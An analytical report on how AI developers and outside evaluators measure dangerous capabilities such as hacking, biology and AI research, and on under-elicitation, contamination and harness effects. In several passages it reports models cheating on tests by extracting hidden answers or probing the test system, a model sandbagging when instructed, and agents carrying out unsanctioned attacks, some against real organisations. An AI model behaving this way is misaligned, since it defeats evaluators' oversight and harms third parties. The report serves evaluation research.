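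However, the results do suggest that OpenAI's harness understated the difference between GPT-5 and earlier models. De Moor and Ziegler mention that o3 had been of little use in their system. Naptime had produced a similar pattern. With Meta's prompt and 20 attempts at buffer overflows, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.20. With Naptime, they scored 0.21 and 1.00. A poor harness can make a new model look no more dangerous than an old one, even when a capable attacker would find the new model much more useful.

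XBOW had a commercial interest in saying that GPT-5 was powerful and that its own product brought out that power, and outsiders can't check its private benchmark. But its claim is consistent with Pattern Labs' finding that GPT-5 was better than o3. OpenAI published that finding in its own system card, though a company determined to make GPT-5 look weak would have had good reason to leave it out. OpenAI's reasoning is the weaker part of its case, because scores that a developer expects to be too low are a poor basis for ruling out a danger. Neither XBOW nor Pattern Labs claimed that GPT-5 had reached the High threshold.

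### More mixed findings in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that outsiders have reportedly used better harnesses to reveal more hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had found. Other work from 2026 found no such gain, or found that developers' scores were too high.

*Every Model Cheats* (2026) argues that cheating inflates hacking scores. For example, a model may look up the answer online or probe the system that runs the test instead of solving the challenge. Even under the study's strictest conditions, eight models passed some challenges by cheating. OpenAI and xAI reported their hacking scores without correcting for this. Anthropic excluded cheated passes from Claude Opus 4.7's software engineering scores but didn't check its hacking scores in the same way. A company that wanted its model to look useful and harmless would probably do the opposite, because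 the correction can only lower scores, and high software engineering scores help to sell the model. However, breaking into the system that runs a test is itself a form of hacking, so excluding those passes could make a model look safer than it is.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* reports that an unnamed model gained almost nothing from a larger token budget on Cybench, even though it had regularly run out of tokens. The more likely explanation was that the model used its tokens unproductively, but a tester could easily have assumed that the limit was holding it back.

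Some developers now warn in advance that their harnesses may understate a model's hacking ability. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes that model's hacking ability as "competent but clearly bounded" after a test on 50 challenges from Irregular, and adds that a stronger harness could raise the score materially. OpenAI had given nearly the same warning about GPT-5. These warnings are honest, but they don't include an estimate of how much higher the score might go.

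### Academics as a comparison group

Most academics who test AI have no model to sell, so their results offer a rough check on whether developers' incentives explain understated capabilities. *Frontier Lag*, an audit first posted in May 2026, suggests that academics also understate what AI can do. It searched 112,303 candidate papers published since 2022 and identified 18,574 that had tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education.

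The audit compared the strongest model in each paper with the best one available when the researchers ran their tests. It measured the gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. Among the 12,668 papers it could place on the index, about 82% used a weaker model than the best available, and the median paper was 10.45 points behind. That is about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap was growing by 4.07 points a year.

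Most papers don't state when the tests took place, so the audit's estimate of the gap depends on the assumption that those tests happened 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and used a model on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. These papers may also have been more careful than the rest.

The audit found no sign that academics' own motives, such as wanting to show that AI is overrated, led them to test outdated models. If they had, papers with negative conclusions should have used more outdated models than papers with positive ones. The models in the negative papers were an estimated 0.29 points closer to the best model than those in the positive papers, with a margin of error that included zero.

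But academics are an imperfect comparison for developers. The audit mainly measured the use of old or cheap models, and a company testing its own latest model can't make that mistake. The audit also didn't re-run any of the tests, so it can't show which conclusions would have changed with a better model.

Academics and developers are most alike in how they report their methods. Among 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21% stated whether it was on, and Reed and colleagues found that leading developers also left out details of elicitation. But academics often have limited money and access to models, while a developer has unrestricted access to its own. The audit makes it more plausible that people understate AI's abilities without a commercial motive, but neglect is harder to excuse in a company that has the money and access to do better.

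### Which re-runs get published

Because outsiders are likelier to publish a surprising score than a confirmation, published re-runs will make under-elicitation look more common than it is.

Suppose outsiders re-run 100 hazard evaluations, and the developer had badly under-elicited the model in ten of them. If the outsiders publish all ten of those results but only nine of the other 90, then 10 of the 19 published re-runs (53%) show bad under-elicitation, although the true rate is 10%. If they published half of the other 90 instead, the figure would fall to 18%.

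Outsiders also choose which tests to repeat, and both groups chose promising places to look for missed ability. Glazunov and Brand chose a test that gave models no room to reason, and Palisade chose one written for high-school students. Palisade also tried several agent designs on the same tasks and reported the best result, which probably inflated its score slightly, but not by enough to explain 53 extra tasks.

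The gap between 0.02 and 0.71 is too large for chance to explain, although chance alone could let one of several outside teams beat a developer, as the n/(n+1) calculation showed. Selective publication can't explain the result either, because GPT-4 Turbo did exploit the flaws. Naptime and Palisade's runs with GPT-4o are enough to show that widely used tests have missed a great deal of hacking ability.

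These re-runs are much weaker evidence about how developers treat their own models. Naptime's biggest gain came from an OpenAI model that Meta had tested. Palisade repeated a Google DeepMind test with OpenAI's models, and XBOW used a different test from OpenAI's. None compared a developer's hacking score for its own model with an outsider's score for the same model on the same tasks. METR's and Anthropic's results for Claude Sonnet 3.6 come closer, but they are about AI research instead of hacking.

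## Tests by government institutes and invited evaluators

Government institutes and invited evaluators test the newest models, often before release and with some filters switched off. Their results can be compared more closely with the developer's own than the public re-runs could, because they cover the same model the developer has just rated.

### The UK institute's hacking tests

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and claimed it was exceptionally good at finding security flaws. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Willison (2026) took the results as support for Anthropic's claims.

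AISI then received a newer checkpoint of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two models that each had a 45% chance of finishing would differ by three or more in ten attempts about 26% of the time. But the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, an exercise involving industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the first version had never done. A test of an early checkpoint can therefore understate what a later checkpoint of the same model can do.

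GPT-5.5 finished the exercise The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts by AISI's count, or 2 of 10 according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, finished it in 7 of 10. The gap is five attempts by OpenAI's count, and two equally good models would differ by that much or more only about 4% of the time. Sol never finished a similar exercise with antivirus software on every machine, though it reached step 21 of 23 in three attempts.

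OpenAI rated both models High for hacking, but not Critical. AISI's results fit that rating. AISI judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security, once somebody had given it access and told it to attack. However, these tests could hardly have contradicted OpenAI, because the Critical level involves attacks on hardened targets, and The Last Ones has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Even ten successes out of ten would not have shown whether a model had reached the Critical level.

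AISI also deliberately under-elicits in some tests. It kept its 2.5-million-token cap and a simple harness to compare models over time. In May 2026 it explained that without the cap, the newest models succeeded too often for it to estimate how long a task they could complete. Outside evaluators therefore don't always elicit a model's capabilities more fully than its developer does.

### Irregular's tests on real products

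In *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular tested Sol on ordinary software and devices, with no planted flaws and no hints about where to look. It ran the model without the safeguards against hacking that OpenAI uses in deployment, and it reported the success rates of its best-performing harness. Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 had solved 11 of 205.

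Irregular concluded that Sol was slightly better at hacking than GPT-5.5, which had already found the most severe of the flaws. OpenAI called the GPT-5.6 models "a meaningful step up". Irregular thus judged the advance to be smaller than OpenAI did, whereas someone who suspects under-elicitation would expect the developer to give the lower estimate. AISI's results, with seven finishes against two, seem closer to OpenAI's description. Irregular and AISI used different tasks, and the choice of tasks evidently affects how large the advance appears.

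Irregular found that Sol could exploit previously unknown flaws in a widely used database and in current mobile phones. Irregular saw clear limits against hardened targets, though the finding sounds close to OpenAI's Critical level. In OpenAI's own test on hardened software, Sol worked for days on many lines of attack at once and produced promising leads but no complete exploit.

The two companies describe what appear to be the same flaws differently. OpenAI's summary says the database flaw let read-only users change and delete data, while Irregular says it let them run commands on the server. OpenAI says the phone flaw let a malicious app read other apps' data, and Irregular adds that the app could modify or delete it. Irregular may have learned more after OpenAI wrote its summary, but anyone who read only the system card saw the less severe description.

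Irregular retested Sol as a comparison for GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Sol solved 34 of 226 challenges (15%), up from about 10% in the first test. On hard challenges, its success rate rose from 5% to 17%. The set of challenges had changed, and Irregular doesn't say how much of the rise came from that. Because one tester's results for the same model can differ this much, a similar gap between a developer's results and an outsider's is weak evidence of under-elicitation.

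Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges but none in the most difficult group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One of Astra's best results, an exploit for a common browser, worked with the browser's content sandbox turned off. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to escape the sandbox. OpenAI still rated Astra Critical, which Irregular's results alone would not support. OpenAI had its own evidence, and its phrase "well-protected" may describe a less demanding standard than "fully hardened". But a company that wanted to choose the lower rating could have cited Irregular's results to justify it.

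AISI's published work on Astra concerned what the model tends to do rather than what it can do. In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. TNW gave the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol. OpenAI had claimed that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and this is the sharpest conflict between a developer and an outsider in 2026. Greater ability may explain part of the increase, since a model that is better at hacking completes more of the attacks it starts.

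### Tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards agency, has published several evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier in overall ability. AISI estimated that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind in hacking. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is not wholly independent, because it relies partly on the developer's self-reported results.

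In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice using any of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, while the best models did so with 20 on average. Kimi K3 still finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, about three months after AISI first reported that a model could.

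These studies compare Chinese models with American ones, not with the Chinese developers' claims. They show how far a Chinese model is behind American ones, but not whether its developer under-elicited it.

### METR's three answers for one model

In June 2026 METR tried to measure Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored the attempts in which Sol cheated.

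| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given; far outside the reliable range |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if the tester discards the three cheated attempts. A 50% horizon depends on where the success rate falls below half, so tasks of this length count as within the model's reach under the second and third scoring rules but not the first. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The two larger horizon estimates are extrapolations, since none of the tasks takes a person much more than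 a day.

None of the rules for scoring cheating is clearly right. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, but counting it as failure can understate ability, because the model might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut had been closed. METR says the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats. METR's usual rule makes Sol about equal to Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer, while the most generous rule multiplies the estimate by more than 20. Two honest testers with the same model and transcripts could therefore produce estimates that differ by more than most of the gaps people attribute to weak elicitation.

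METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and was below the Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI had made the stronger claim that Sol was below High, the lower of the two thresholds. METR's conclusion is compatible with that claim but doesn't confirm it.

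Cheating affects other outside tests too. AISI found that every model it checked had tried to cheat. The Decoder gives AISI's rates as 12.6% of test runs for Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. In an earlier test, CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved three tasks on the hacking benchmark Cybench using answers it found online, and o3 had solved one that way. If the developer removes such successes from its score and the outside tester does not, the outside score can be higher for that reason alone.

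Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, could lower scores. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Sol an incentive to answer incorrectly, and the model's accuracy didn't drop. That is mildly reassuring about Sol, but OpenAI reports that Astra can underperform undetected when told to.

### The laboratory trial of novices

Most outside tests of whether AI models pose biological dangers use questions or computer tasks. A randomised trial published in February 2026 instead put 153 novices in a laboratory, some with AI models from mid-2025 and others with only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of steps, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

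These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had about a one-in-four chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The result is still strong evidence that mid-2025 models could not guide most novices through the work.

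The trial is much weaker evidence about the models of 2026. OpenAI described its models of April 2025 as being on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices, and by July 2026 it was treating the whole GPT-5.6 family as High for biology. SecureBio, which tested GPT-5.6 for OpenAI, concluded that the model could substantially help some people, including laboratory experts with little computing experience, though its judgement still had important limitations. The trial also tested novices rather than such experts. Novices may not know which questions to ask or which answers to distrust, so a skilled user might have elicited more from the same models.

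No comparable trial with 2026 models had appeared by October 2026. AISI published two biology studies that month, one on whether coding agents can rebuild biological AI tools from limited information and the other on filtering the training data of protein models. Its other October posts covered security, good practice and the behaviour of Mythos 5, and none included a new hacking score for a frontier model.

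### How often outsiders disagreed

The table compares developers' stated positions with outside results from 2025 and 2026. It includes METR's test of GPT-5, summarised in Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. "Equal" means the outside result fits the developer's position, not that two scores matched.

| Model and subject | Developer's position | Outside tester and access | Outside result | Compared with the developer |
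|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, hacking | Below High | Irregular, commissioned by OpenAI | Limited help to a moderately skilled attacker | Equal |
| GPT-5, autonomy | Safe enough to release | METR, with a nondisclosure agreement and legal review | Horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes; no catastrophic risk found | Equal |
| Claude Mythos Preview, hacking | Exceptionally good at finding flaws | AISI, before release | The Last Ones finished in 3 of 10 attempts | Equal |
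| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | No separate claim | AISI, later access | 6 of 10 | Not comparable |
| GPT-5.5, hacking | High, below Critical | AISI, working with OpenAI | 3 of 10 | Equal |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hacking | High, below Critical | AISI, before release | 7 of 10 | Equal |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hacking | High, and a meaningful step up | Irregular, deployment safeguards off | 19 of 197 challenges; slightly better than GPT-5.5 | Equal on the rating, lower on the advance |
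| GPT-5.6 Sol, AI research | Below High | METR, including a version without safeguards | Below Critical; no robust horizon | Not comparable |
| GPT-5.6, biology | High | SecureBio, working with OpenAI | Substantial help to some users | Equal |
| GPT-6 Astra, hacking | Critical | Irregular, working with OpenAI | 86 of 226 challenges; no fully hardened target | Lower |
| GPT-6 Astra, conduct | Better than Sol at staying in scope | AISI, in simulations | More unsanctioned attacks than earlier OpenAI models | Worse, but not a test of ability |
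| DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | None compared | CAISI, open weights | About 8 months behind the frontier | Not comparable |
| GLM-5.2, hacking | None compared | AISI, open weights | 4 to 7 months behind | Not comparable |
| Kimi K3, hacking | None compared | UK AISI / CAISI, shortly before planned open release | 1 of 10 | Not comparable |

Eight comparisons test a developer's claim about ability. Seven results were consistent with the developer's rating or main claim, one was lower, and none were higher. Including METR's older result for Claude Sonnet 3.6 would add one higher result, since METR's score was more than double Anthropic's on the same AI research tasks.

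These comparisons give much less cause for concern than the published re-runs did. But they use broad ratings, which are more likely to match than scores are, so a developer could underestimate a model considerably and still put it in the right category if the model wasn't near a threshold. Seven of the eight comparisons also concern OpenAI, so they provide almost no evidence about Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

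### How access shapes the results

Developers decide who may test a closed model before release. A developer that expected an embarrassing result could refuse, so the tests that do take place would overstate how often outside testers' results agree with developers' own. Outsiders can test open-weight models without permission, but most of those are not among the most dangerous models.

A developer's ratings can also agree with outside testers' findings because the developer took those findings into account. OpenAI could do this for GPT-5.6, since it published its ratings in the same document as the findings of AISI, Irregular, METR and SecureBio. This is a sensible use of outside testers, but it means the final ratings can't show what OpenAI would have concluded from its own tests alone, and those are the tests suspected of under-elicitation.

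Short tests lower outsiders' scores, which makes a developer's weak testing harder to notice. The two institutes published their Kimi K3 results a week after its release. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only a selection of tests, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability came from a single benchmark. In their posts about closed models, AISI and Irregular don't specify how many days the testers had.

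Filters matter most when one side tests with them on and the other with them off. In the joint test, the closed American models ran without system-level safeguards, while Kimi K3 kept its own. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, but if they had, the comparison would have exaggerated the gap between the models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute disables some filters and gives models access to the open internet to find out what they can do, which should raise scores.

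Testing by government institutes also carries risks. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems, and found that some agents in a hacking test had acted against real people and organisations. AISI has since tightened the security of its tests. If the changes restrict what agents can reach online, scores from before and after July may not be comparable.

The testers' financial incentives are harder to assess because they disclose little about payment. METR lists the access OpenAI gave it for the Sol test, including the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness, but doesn't mention payment. In both of its posts, Irregular thanks OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security" but doesn't state who paid. Delaney and colleagues' concern that testers may be lenient to win work could apply here. Government institutes don't need the income,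 but they do need developers to keep giving them access. CAISI might also have an interest in finding American models ahead. It estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro is eight months behind overall, while AISI estimates four to seven months in hacking, but the estimates could differ because they cover different capabilities.

A developer that must approve publication can block unwelcome findings. METR tested Sol under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, much the same terms as for its review of gpt-oss. METR understood that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it reports that the check did not change its conclusions or tone. METR could publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal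 oversight.

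## How advertised benchmark scores hold up when outsiders repeat them

People who suspect that developers test weakly for dangerous capabilities usually also suspect that they test hard for general ones. If the second suspicion is right, outsiders who repeat a general benchmark with an ordinary set-up should often get lower scores than advertised. But they could also get lower scores because the developer used a different version of the model, or because something went wrong in their own test.

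### Choosing a favourable prompt

The most systematic evidence comes from embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search or sort it by meaning. Many accept a short instruction along with the text. MTEB, a popular collection of benchmarks for these models, runs each task with a single instruction, which developers may supply themselves. *One prompt is not enough* (Kostiuk and Enevoldsen, 2026) tested six freely available models with about 40 plausible instructions for each of 11 tasks, and compared the range of scores with MTEB's single reported score.

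Most models had reported scores above the median. The choice of instruction usually mattered little, with a standard deviation of around 2–6% of the average score, but on some tasks it reached 30–45% for the BGE family of models. On a task that involves sorting Amazon reviews, the model KaLM scored 0.96 when the instruction named the task and 0.81 when it was only "Assign a category to this text". Kostiuk and Enevoldsen estimate that a developer who tries a few instructions can gain up to 10 percentage points at almost no cost.

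The paper stresses that developers can raise their scores this way without intending to. A developer tries several instructions while building a model and reports the one that worked best, which raises the score in the same way as picking the best of nine set-ups. The effect on rankings is less clear. The paper says that BGE's largest model would rise from fifth place to third if it alone used its best instructions. But when the results were resampled in the same paper, the model's average rank improved only from 4.1 to 3.9, and it stayed behind the model in third.

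Some reported scores were too low. BGE's were near the bottom of the range on three tasks, including tweet sentiment classification. MTEB had run these models on every task with an instruction written for search, "Represent this sentence for searching relevant passages". Developers have an incentive to score well on public leaderboards, so this looks like neglect. It shows that under-elicitation also happens on general benchmarks. All six models are small, and large chatbots may respond differently to changes in wording.

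### Questions the model has seen before

An advertised score can also be too high because of contamination, where test questions leak into a model's training data. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared models' scores on the original questions of four benchmarks with their scores on reworded versions. A model that has memorised a question should do better on the original wording, while one that has the skill should do about equally well on both.

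Xiao and Cheng checked this method on versions of Llama 2 that earlier researchers had deliberately trained on the test questions. That training gave the models an advantage of about 19 percentage points on the original wording. Xiao and Cheng then ranked 47 public models by each kind of question. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Only 3 of 188 combinations of model and benchmark showed a clear advantage for the model over its peers on two separate checks.

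The paper's title overstates what this shows about public models. The 19 points come from models that were deliberately contaminated, and the method compares public models with each other, so it can't detect contamination they all share. The models are also fairly old. The finding is good evidence that contamination rarely changed which model ranked first, but not that the scores were accurate.

Shared contamination matters more for hazard evaluations than for rankings, because hazard evaluations often compare a score with a fixed threshold. If leaked questions add ten points to every model's score, the ranking stays the same, but a model that would have scored 45% scores 55% and crosses a threshold of 50%. Contamination tends to make models look more dangerous, which is the opposite of what under-elicitation does.

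GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw from memory. OpenAI then built a test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on this newer test, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, since some of the newer flaws may be impossible to exploit fully.

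Contamination has also affected SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI used to advertise its models and to test them for dangerous capabilities. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI called the benchmark increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro. Epoch AI now rates it as flawed on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, propose measuring inflation with fresh tests, which they generate from new scientific papers and use only once. They match each fresh test with a public one and divide the difference between the public and fresh scores by the average of the two. A model with 80% on a public mathematics test and 60% on a fresh one would get 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. But it would get the same number if the fresh test were simply harder. On the fresh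 tests, models reorder sentences, fill gaps or choose the next passage, which is quite different from solving a mathematics problem. The measure is therefore better for comparing models than for deciding whether one developer's score is inflated.

### Scores that outsiders could repeat

Epoch AI compared eight companies' advertised scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with its own results for the same models. None of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was 2.8 points, for Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta scored at 69.8% and Epoch at 67%. Epoch's scores for DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Large were slightly higher than the published ones.

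The published scores may still tilt slightly in developers' favour. Mistral's came from a third party, but six of the seven that developers reported themselves were higher than Epoch's. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, six or more of seven would favour the developer about 6% of the time. But the average difference for the seven was only 1.1 points, which is far too small to change anyone's view of a model. Epoch's test could miss gaps of up to about four to six points for any single model. GPQA Diamond also leaves less room for elicitation than a benchmark on which a model uses tools for hours.

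Harnesses matter much more on coding benchmarks. The Decoder reports that Epoch AI saw the same model's score on SWE-bench Verified vary by up to 15 points between harnesses. The service that hosts a model can matter even more. GLM-4.6, an open-weight model, scored around 80% on GPQA Diamond through some hosts and below 40% through others. In its discussion of why benchmarking is hard, Epoch identifies faults at these services as the biggest source of error and notes that they affect newer models most. An outsider who tests a model in its first week may therefore get a low score even if the developer's figure is accurate.

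Competitors also re-run each other's models, and they have an interest in low scores. For the Astra announcement, OpenAI ran Anthropic's models on a medical benchmark itself. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it gave Claude's scores under the official settings instead of those from Anthropic's report, which used modified tasks and grading. The two companies' documents therefore give different scores for the same benchmark, though neither set is necessarily dishonest. OpenAI also included some comparisons that Astra lost, such as Humanity's Last Exam with tools, on which Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65%.

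### o3 and Llama 4

The best-known failure to repeat an advertised score involves o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 could solve 25% of FrontierMath problems. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reported that Epoch, which created the benchmark, later measured about 10%. According to Crouse (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3*, Epoch published this result on 18 April 2025, soon after OpenAI released the model.

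OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had openly attributed the result to aggressive use of computing during the test. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing or different questions, since one version of the benchmark had 180 problems and a later one had 290. Different questions alone probably can't explain the gap. If the larger set included the smaller one, a model that solved 45 of the original 180 problems and none of the 110 new ones would still score about 16%. The released o3 was also a different model from the version OpenAI had demonstrated in December, so customers couldn't have reproduced the score even with the same harness.

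OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI says in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems for the benchmark, and admits that it hadn't been clear enough about their relationship. The funding could have made Epoch reluctant to embarrass OpenAI, but Epoch published the lower score.

The o3 case comes close to the pattern that sceptics describe. OpenAI used a lot of computing power to show off o3's mathematics but counted only one attempt in its AI research tests. However, it allowed 12 attempts in its hacking tests and only one on SWE-bench Verified, neither of which fits the pattern.

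According to the reports mentioned earlier, Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 on a public leaderboard and released a different one. If so, an outsider could measure the released model accurately and still not match Meta's score. Liang and colleagues also cite reports that Meta trained Llama 4 on test data. Epoch's GPQA result can't show whether it did, since memorised answers would raise Epoch's score as much as Meta's.

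### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features for long conversations, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarise the conversation when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at six reasoning settings.

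| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning than in its best run on the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter run also cost less, so higher spending doesn't explain the better score.

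OpenAI advertised a score of 99.9% for Astra. ARC Prize measured both that score and the lower one, so the lower one doesn't show that OpenAI exaggerated. ARC Prize prefers the Standard harness for comparing companies, but this harness under-elicits Astra in the sense used here, because a capable user would turn on the features that OpenAI provides. The higher score is therefore the relevant one for judging whether Astra is dangerous.

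The comparison with other models is more misleading. OpenAI's announcement places Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and discloses in a footnote that Astra ran in OpenAI's own harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. TNW admits that its own launch coverage repeated the comparison without the caveat.

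OpenAI already knew that the Standard harness lowered Sol's score. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI reports that it was puzzled by Sol's low score and examined its games. The harness was deleting Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI fixed both problems, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, using about a sixth as many output tokens.

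Somebody noticed a suspiciously low score, read the transcripts, and changed the set-up, as thorough elicitation requires. OpenAI handled one of Astra's hazard scores differently. In a protein-design test, Astra had to identify the one protein in each group of five that binds to a target, without being told that there was only one. Astra and a helpful-only version of it both scored 0.0%, while Sol had scored 7.6%. Picking one protein at random would be right about 20% of the time, so the zero suggests a problem with how Astra answered, such as naming several proteins or none, and is weak evidence about its knowledge of biology.

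OpenAI retired this test without explaining the zero, though it did read transcripts and found that some earlier versions of the model had guessed the number of correct answers from a variable's name. It had begun working on replacements before it tested Astra, and it based Astra's rating on a newer set of tests, so the zero probably didn't change the rating. But OpenAI publicly diagnosed and fixed a low score on a puzzle game and didn't do the same for a low score on a test of dangerous biology.

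### Coding and hacking tests at the same company

One company's coding and hacking tests make a closer comparison, because both involve writing and running code and the company chooses the set-up for each. The table draws on the launch announcement and system card for Astra, both from 3 September 2026. It also includes the tests of AI research, which OpenAI treats as a hazard too.

| | Coding (general) | Hacking (hazard) | AI research (hazard) |
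|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | Not stated | Five on ExploitBench; one and four on SRE-Bench; not stated on ExploitGym | Not stated; up to three graded submissions per run on MLE-Bench Revised |
| Computing budget | Best result at any reasoning setting; token limits not stated | Best result at any reasoning setting; on ExploitGym, no time limit but a token cap of unstated size | Five hours on PostTrainBench Lite, half the usual limit |
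| Tools | Not stated | Source code and debugging tools on ExploitBench; web access in expert tests | One GPU and internet access on PostTrainBench Lite |
| Harness | Instructions like those in OpenAI's Codex product on FrontierCode; otherwise not stated | Codex with up to 64 subagents in expert tests; otherwise not stated | MLE-Bench Revised run without OpenAI's test-time harness; otherwise not stated |
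| Safeguards | Not stated | Off for ExploitBench, ExploitGym and expert tests | Not stated |
| Example scores | 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0; 74.1% on DeepSWE | 42.4% on ExploitGym; 88.0% on SRE-Bench with one attempt | 78% on finding bugs in OpenAI's own experiments |
| OpenAI's conclusion | Its best model for software engineering | Critical | Below High |

OpenAI disclosed more about its hacking tests than about its coding tests, and nothing in the table suggests that it tried less hard on hacking. It removed ExploitGym's six-hour limit, although it thinks this made little difference. In the expert tests, Astra worked for 29 hours on an attack against a browser build. The experts then found that the build lacked some of the usual protections, so they had Astra adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The experts could supervise but not offer ideas, so a skilled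 attacker working with Astra might have achieved more.

OpenAI also used hacking scores to promote the model. The announcement's second paragraph lists Astra's 100% on ExploitBench alongside its scores in mathematics and puzzle games. This fits the argument that dangerous capabilities can serve as publicity, and the earlier expectation that developers would try harder on hacking than on dangerous capabilities with no obvious customers.

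The AI research tests were more limited. In PostTrainBench Lite, the model has to improve a small language model, and OpenAI cut the time from ten hours to five. With 12 tasks on one GPU each, this saves 60 GPU-hours per round of testing, a tiny amount for a company of OpenAI's size. For MLE-Bench Revised, a set of machine learning competitions, OpenAI used a special harness to produce strong reference solutions, then graded solutions Astra produced without it. A company that wanted to automate its research would presumably use the better harness. But OpenAI wanted the reference solutions as a standard, and its system card gives no score for Astra with the harness.

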